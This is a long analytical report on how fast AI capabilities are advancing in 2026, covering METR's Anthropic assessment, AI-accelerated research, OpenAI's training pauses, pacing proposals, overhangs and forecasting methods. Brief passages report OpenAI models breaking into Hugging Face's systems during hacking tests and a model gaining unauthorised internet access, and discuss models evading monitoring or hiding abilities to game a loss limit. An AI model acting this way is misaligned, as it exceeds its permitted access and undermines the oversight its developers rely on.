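More direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's team, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free tokens. Lorica notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

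The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR calls its overall estimate that progress has doubled in speed highly uncertain, and wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

METR offers two possible reasons why the factor is only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

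METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it to avoid helping competitors. Even the full evidence may not be decisive, since METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about it.

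### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic may only have caught up with OpenAI. The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models drove that acceleration, while Anthropic's showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's own rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace has doubled only once. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

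This explanation fits METR's lower factor for all developers and Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when companies began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, but METR's reasons for that judgment are redacted.

A larger model could also explain some of the gain. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family larger than its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased models don't fit this explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. That leaves a substantial acceleration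 that AI assistance could explain, though it is smaller than METR's central estimate.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the increase in three steps.

The first step accounts for training compute, which didn't speed up. Suppose compute and better algorithms each used to provide half of all progress. To double the overall rate of progress while compute continues at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, they have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

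Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute are equally important, and compute follows its old trend, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the required increase in labor is about tenfold. Anthropic employees have informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models.

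Tenfold labor in this sense means that every researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person. Cotra adds that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If Anthropic gave its researchers a growing share of its chips, as Tadepalli argues, a smaller increase in labor could have produced the same progress. The required labor also falls if 80% of the speed-up came from AI, or if the factor of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, an overall factor of 1.4 means algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times as much labor before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

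Other data from Anthropic suggest a smaller increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Since coding is only part of research, this doesn't make researchers 8 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase in code implies researchers' productivity more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

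### How much research AI can do

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) estimates that in October, AI agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them unaided, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

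In his case for skepticism, Ramez Naam compares benchmarks with real work. The comparison suggests that AI is much less useful than its test scores imply, and that the gap is growing. AI research is also real work, so rising scores could greatly exaggerate how much research labor AI provides.

Naam is right that the level is much lower in practice than on benchmarks, according to a rough check with METR's formula for time horizons. With a steepness of 1, succeeding at 46% of three-hour tasks corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2.6 hours. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's own tasks, about ten times as long.

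The growth rates are closer. A success rate of 23% on the same tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 54 minutes, so OpenAI's horizon for real work nearly tripled in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. METR's benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months. The gap grew by about a third, as Naam would expect, but the ability to do real research still grew very fast. Actual growth may have been even faster, because researchers probably hand over harder tasks as their agents improve.

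If this trend continues, agents would succeed at 90% of such tasks in early 2028, close to OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. But a researcher also has to do work that takes weeks and decide what is worth trying. There is some evidence that models' judgment is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Models also tend to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

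### Whether the feedback is strong enough

AI can speed up research without causing an acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback must be to sustain it, measured in ECI points. They estimate that doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the next doubling of efficiency to happen equally fast, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

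They compare this with Anthropic's experience between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start, nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic staff reported a 4-fold gain, or 9% per point. This is well below the threshold, even though the 4-fold figure is probably too high.

The latest self-reports don't show that the feedback has become stronger since then, though it may have. If the reported gain rose from 4-fold in April 2026 to 12-fold in November, it tripled in about half a year. According to dprkay, Anthropic's internal index was rising by 29 points a year, or about 15 points in that time. Tripling over 15 points is a gain of about 8% per point, still only half of what self-sustaining acceleration would need. Both self-reports are informal, though, and the internal index isn't exactly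 comparable with the public one.

Progress can therefore double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. It adds that feedback could become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, so the current speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI has crossed the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% figure write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

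### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Cotra and Denain call the acceleration very striking. AI doing research is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining, it could apply all of this work together and then use computing power it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger runs. Gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat.

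At the old rate, two years of progress would lower the loss by 0.044, which takes under four months at the new rate. So delayed research alone can't explain the break unless it lowered the loss by much more than the old rate suggests. It may have, since the old rate was slow partly because pretraining had stalled. The larger runs would add to the effect. If gw is right, the loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

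The ECI shows no matching break. In a research note on December 5, 2026, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two models could differ in loss without differing equally in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the note.

The loss curve is therefore weak evidence that AI is accelerating its own development, and better evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

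### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

The premise that hardware doesn't have to grow faces two practical problems. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips limits how many tests they can run at once. Companies also need months to train each new generation of models.

The need for experiments can raise the threshold for r. If labor and experimental compute are equally important, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling labor alone increases research effort only 1.4-fold. If experimental compute stayed the same, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

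Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, researchers can train a test model of the same ability with half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many tests. Research effort then grows as fast as efficiency again, and the threshold falls back to 1. This works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it doesn't help with ideas they need to test at the full scale of a frontier run, because such a test takes the same number of operations however good the algorithms are.

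*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports opposite results from two models using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, so it leaves open which case is closer to reality. The recent evidence from Anthropic is somewhat encouraging for the optimists, but the company's computing power was still growing quickly, so the evidence can't show what would happen if growth in chips stopped.

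Better algorithms can also shorten training. If algorithms became twice as efficient, a company could train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. It couldn't get the full benefit of both, so training time would slow an acceleration but not necessarily stop it.

### Spurts of progress

AI might also speed up research only temporarily, until it has found the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging fruit. In their model, a company that adopts such agents progresses rapidly at first, then slows down when only the harder improvements are left.

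Progress can stall even if AI is extremely good at one part of the work. For example, suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts one process's compute use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so efficiency could at most double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

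Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making models run faster. Designing a new kind of network is harder to check, and past progress in algorithms came largely from rare changes of this type. If AI can't find them, its contribution may come in spurts. But a spurt could also help bring about the next big improvement, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

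For the same reason, AI could accelerate in programming and mathematics without improving much at other work. This would add little to economic growth and might not bring in enough money for more chips. A broader acceleration would also speed up technology in general, though AI would still be ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI capable of replacing human researchers in general would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

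### Erdil's longer forecast

Some researchers who take the feedback seriously still expect it to take many more years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

One argument for a longer wait is that a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back, a concern for which Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil and two coauthors. Adding AI researchers doesn't remove this limit if the missing data is experience that people gain slowly at work. The usual reply is that AI can help build the next tasks for reinforcement learning, so this kind of data may become easier to produce as AI improves. That reply is more convincing for tasks with automatic checks, where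 AI research has already sped up, than for work in which it takes years to find out whether a decision was right.

The observed acceleration is consistent with a forecast like Erdil's. AI has gone from providing little research labor to providing a lot, and that change alone could double the pace of progress for a year or two while chips were still becoming more plentiful. A much stronger test would be whether the pace stayed high after the growth of a company's computing power slowed. But a median of 2040 becomes harder to defend if the success rate on real research tasks keeps rising as it did in 2026, especially if it also rises for tasks that take weeks.

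## Whether AI could be slowed by choice

Companies, voters and governments could also slow AI on purpose. This is the clearest way for AI to slow while other technology carries on, because a decision can apply to AI alone. A recession or an electricity shortage would hurt many industries, but a limit on training large models would leave battery makers and drug companies free to work as before, except that they would lose any help better AI might have given them.

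One company can pause its work, several companies can agree on a common limit, or governments can restrict training or the building of data centers. How much these measures slow AI depends heavily on how many developers they cover. If one company pauses and its competitors don't, the best model in the world keeps getting better.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In early August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its safety rules required it to slow development until it had better safeguards.

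On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

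In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

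These decisions had little visible effect on the pace of progress. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the ECI and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's record of 174. That 5-point gain in under three months outpaces the usual 14 points a year, though it is within the margin of error.

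The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days, and its models' time horizon normally doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon would be about 15% shorter than without the pauses. METR's measurements aren't precise enough to detect a difference that small. Pretraining loss wouldn't show the August pause either, because it concerned reinforcement learning.

A larger effect may still come. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company still expected new models soon but that the pause would affect later releases (刘 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A delayed release slows research less than a training pause does, because the company can still learn from the unreleased model.

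The new safeguards may cause a longer delay than the pauses did. 刘 reports that monitoring takes about 20% of the computation that the monitored models use. If monitoring added 20% to all of a company's computation, it would set the company back about seven weeks, assuming its computation grows fourfold a year. Seven weeks is an upper bound because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this closely, and the delay would happen only once.

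Outsiders also can't be sure why a company pauses. Some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that a safety pause could be an excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September to preserve capacity.

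The rest of the industry kept going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Anthropic set the record of 174 on November 9, about a week before Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had caught up. The pauses may have reduced OpenAI's lead, but they didn't stop the frontier from advancing.

### Amodei's call for slower progress

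In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned models could do. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

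The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which would help verify a slowdown but doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that includes speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development.

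There is no sign yet that the call has slowed Anthropic, which released its record-setting model two months later. METR estimates that the company's progress has doubled in speed, but the estimate covers a whole year, most of it before the essay, so it can't show whether the call had any effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI's share of the company's research and on how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, so they could later serve as a baseline.

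Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because it would delay AI's benefits and authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Others who favor a slowdown doubt that companies will carry it out. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports slowing down but criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to set a good example. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

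OpenAI wants common rules for a similar reason. A company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to a summary of its position in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

### A common limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" in a November 22 post that also published the company's loss curve. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought. They would then set the next limit.

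Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling as fast as it has since February 2026, it will reach 0.70 around the middle of 2027. At the rate before February 2026, the same drop would have taken about nine years. A limit in this range could therefore begin to matter soon, perhaps before mid-2027, because OpenAI has an unreleased model with a lower loss than any it has released.

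The proposal hasn't slowed anything so far. It doesn't specify the exact limit or who would judge whether a company had met the conditions for crossing it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the published data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

- Loss doesn't show what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
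- Developers can change the figure by arranging the training or the test differently.
- A limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pretraining.

A limit on loss alone could miss a lot of progress. It would have allowed all the progress from GPT-4o to o3, since their losses were nearly the same. It might have sped up some of that progress if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. How much a limit would slow AI today depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretrained models, which nobody knows.

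Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", so it could in principle cover reinforcement learning too. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining them would leave fewer loopholes but make it harder to agree on a single threshold.

Laws can have the same gap. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that planned AI laws relied largely on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods.

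*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the objection about changing the figure with a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. The model gives every word with a Z a probability of zero. Its loss is therefore infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, and it would stay on the permitted side of any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. To catch it, they would have to inspect the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

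Even if companies are honest, a common limit needs to be adjusted for how each one divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Its average loss per token is therefore lower, so it would reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment isn't hard to make.

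### Catching up after a pause

A common objection to pauses is that they create an *overhang*, a stock of improvements that developers have found but not yet used. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once.

Suppose effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from more computing power and threefold from better methods. A company stops training new models for a year, but its researchers keep working and it keeps buying chips. When the pause ends, it has four times the computing power and its methods are three times as efficient, so its next model can have 12 times the effective compute of its last one, the same as if it had never paused.

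The table compares this with two ways of lifting the limit gradually. Effective compute starts at 1, and the pause lasts for the first year.

| Years since the start | No pause | Everything used at once after the pause | At most 24-fold growth a year after the pause | At most 12-fold growth a year after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | jumps from 1 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
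| 2 | 144 | 144 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,728 | 576 | 144 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 20,736 | 13,824 | 1,728 |

Larsen and colleagues accept that Pachocki's limits would create a considerable overhang unless the limits also restricted progress in methods. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. They still favor the limits. Even if progress later catches up completely, the delay provides extra time. In the example, a model that would have arrived halfway through the first year arrives six months late. An overhang makes the pause harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good.

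They add that the catch-up may never happen, because the limits could last or developers could lift them gradually. If growth after the pause is 24-fold a year, the company in the example needs about three and a half years to catch up. If it is 12-fold, the company stays a year behind permanently. The agreement is difficult to enforce because a company that breaks it at the end of the pause can gain a factor of 12 at once, and the temptation grows the longer the limit holds.

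The example probably exaggerates how complete the catch-up would be. Training a model takes months, so the jump wouldn't be instantaneous. Researchers who can't train larger models may miss methods that work well only at a larger scale. AI that helps with research would also stop improving during the pause, and a company without new models might earn less and so have less to spend on chips.

Limits on something other than loss have similar problems. For example, companies that moved computing power from research to other uses could later move it back. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit both training runs and progress in pretraining methods, so that fewer unused improvements accumulate.

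Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, argues that a ban or pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and leave an overhang of computing power when it ended, though Sanders would support a preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. OpenAI's experience in 2026 doesn't settle the argument about overhangs, because its quick return to record scores is consistent with either a catch-up or a pause too short to matter much.

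### Votes against data centers

Voters have restricted AI less directly, by limiting the data centers it needs. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

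These votes were mostly not about the pace of AI, and they restrict other computing too, since data centers also store files and run websites. They can't have slowed AI yet, because existing sites keep operating and a large new one usually takes one to three years to build. Any effect would come mainly from 2027 on.

The effect will be small if companies can build in the next county or another country. It could be larger if the votes spread to whole states or make investors more cautious. Reuters attributed the fall in technology stocks on November 5 partly to worry that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

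Even if all growth in computing power came six months late, AI would be set back by less than six months. With fourfold yearly growth, the delay would leave developers with half the computing power they would otherwise have had at any given time. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, halving computing power shortens the time horizon by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 doublings, or two to three months of progress at the current pace. To slow AI for years, restrictions would have to keep reducing the growth of computing power in most of the places where companies could build.

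## How capability trends are forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

People have published dated forecasts of AI capability for years, and enough of the dates have passed to check how well the methods work. Forecasters mostly use four:

- *Extending a trend.* The forecaster fits a curve to past results and continues it. This works if whatever drove past progress keeps driving it in the same way. The forecaster doesn't need to know what it was.
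- *Forecasting inputs.* The forecaster projects spending or compute and converts it into capability at the past rate, as Whitfill and colleagues did for a compute slowdown. This assumes that the same increase in inputs will keep producing the same increase in capability.
- *Simulating AI research.* A computer program moves forward in small steps of time, and in each step AI does part of the research that improves the next AI. The result depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much of the work AI can do, and nobody has measured either well.
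- *Asking people.* A survey or tournament collects estimates from AI experts or from people who have forecast other things well. This assumes that their skill carries over to the pace of AI.

The methods overlap a lot. Most people who answer surveys have seen the trend lines, and simulations take their starting values from them.

### Three curves through the same points

The choice of curve matters little for the past and a great deal for the future. Epoch AI calculated ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record, and the record rose from 104 to 154. Three simple curves fit these seventeen points about equally well:

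- a straight line that rises 10.9 points a year
- a line with a break, which rises 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after that
- a hyperbola, 41 + 697/(2032 − t), where t is the date in years.

The hyperbola keeps getting steeper and becomes infinite at the start of 2032. The table compares the curves with the record at each date.

| Start of month | Straight line | Line with a break | Hyperbola | Actual record |
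|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 120 | 119 | 118 | 119 |
| January 2025 | 141 | 141 | 140 | 142 |
| November 2026 (the 9th) | 161 | 169 | 176 | 174 |
| January 2028 | 174 | 187 | 215 | – |
| January 2030 | 196 | 218 | 389 | – |

The curves stay within about 4 points of each other over the period of the data, and their typical errors are 3.7, 2.8 and 3.2 points. By January 2030, the line with a break and the hyperbola differ by 171 points, more than twice the record's rise since 2021.

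The scores from 2026 are strong evidence against the straight line, which is now about 13 points too low. They provide little evidence for choosing between the other two curves. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November is closer to the hyperbola, but GPT-6 Astra's 169 in September was about halfway between the two. Both comparisons are rough because of the index's margin of error.

### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

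A fairer test is to fit curves to the early part of a series and measure how well they predict the later part. Epoch AI did this with eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), repeating the test with one more observation in the early part each time until the data ran out. The main score was each curve's typical error over the six months after the data it was fitted to. More flexible curves don't automatically do better on this test, because a curve that follows noise in the early data tends to predict the later data badly.

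The eight candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one break, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), and five smooth curves that bend upward. The smooth curves, from slowest to fastest growth, were a line with a slowly rising slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

Epoch AI tried them on four measures:

| Measure | First forecast uses data up to | Did progress speed up? |
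|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems | January 2025 | No |

Across the three measures where progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best, and a single straight line fit clearly worse. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. These conclusions held for four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or all the main releases of three companies.

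On WeirdML V2, the single straight line fit best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't trained them for much. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Forecasters also could not have fitted the winning curve before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. In June 2024, a forecaster with the same eight curves would have had no reason to expect a jump. The test is good at identifying a new trend after a few models have followed it, but it can't predict one.

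### The break of 2024

Epoch AI had already looked for a break in the ECI series. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two connected lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest error, April 8, 2024. The second line is 1.85 times as steep as the first, which Epoch AI rounds to an acceleration of 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

The obvious objection is that extra parameters always improve a fit. A line with a break can never do worse than a straight line, because a straight line is simply the case where both slopes are equal. Epoch AI therefore used two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. One of them, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is in this case

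AIC = 17 × ln(mean squared error) + 2 × number of parameters

and lower is better. The straight line has two parameters and a mean squared error of 13.9, which gives 48.8. The line with a break has two more, the second slope and the date, and its error is 8.1, which gives 43.6. The better fit is worth 9.2 points, and the extra parameters cost 4. By this criterion, the evidence favors the break by 13.5 to 1. The other criterion has a larger penalty and gives 5.7 to 1.

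That partly answers the objection. The penalty counts the date as one ordinary parameter, but searching through 5,000 dates gives more chances to find a pattern in noise than fitting one ordinary parameter does. The oldest scores are also very uncertain. For example, the interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, runs from 82 to 110. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its date from March 2023 to August 2024.

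Epoch AI didn't compare the break with a smooth acceleration in this analysis. The hyperbola from the earlier table has three parameters and an AIC of 45.5, only 1.9 worse than the line with a break. So progress has almost certainly sped up since 2022, but these seventeen data points hardly show whether it did so suddenly or gradually.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles have changed in a similar way. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it extrapolated an exponential curve because that fitted the data since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also considered a logistic curve, which starts exponentially and then levels off, but rejected it because growth hadn't begun to slow. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in them can lead to almost any estimate of the final level.

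In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then revised the set of tasks and found faster growth over the same years. Kinniment and colleagues published the latest figure in November 2026.

| Published | Models | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
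| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | 4.4 |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 5.4 |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 4.3 |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2024 | 3.6 |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 2.9 |
| November 2026, harder tasks | recent public models | about 3.6 |

A few models account for part of the change in the trend between the old and new tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes lowered the start of the trend line and raised its end, making it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend.

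Much of the fall from 7 months to 3.6 comes from leaving out the slower years before 2024, so it doesn't mean that growth has been speeding up steadily since March 2025. The November 2026 estimate is no faster than either of the estimates METR published in January for models since 2024, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

METR's scale may also distort the trend, because its curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks,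 though both are tenfold increases in length.

The best models crossed the easy range between early 2023 and late 2024, so some of the fast growth in those years could be an artifact. The growth since then can't be, because the horizon has stayed above 30 minutes.

### Time horizons that came early and late

A forecast that extended METR's original trend from March 2025 would have been much too low. Starting from 50 minutes and doubling every 7 months, the horizon would have reached about 6 hours in November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours. Assuming a doubling time of 4 months would have given almost exactly that figure.

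Expectations of much faster progress were also wrong at first. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that models would reach a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

The forecasts for 2026 are harder to score. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the previous model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

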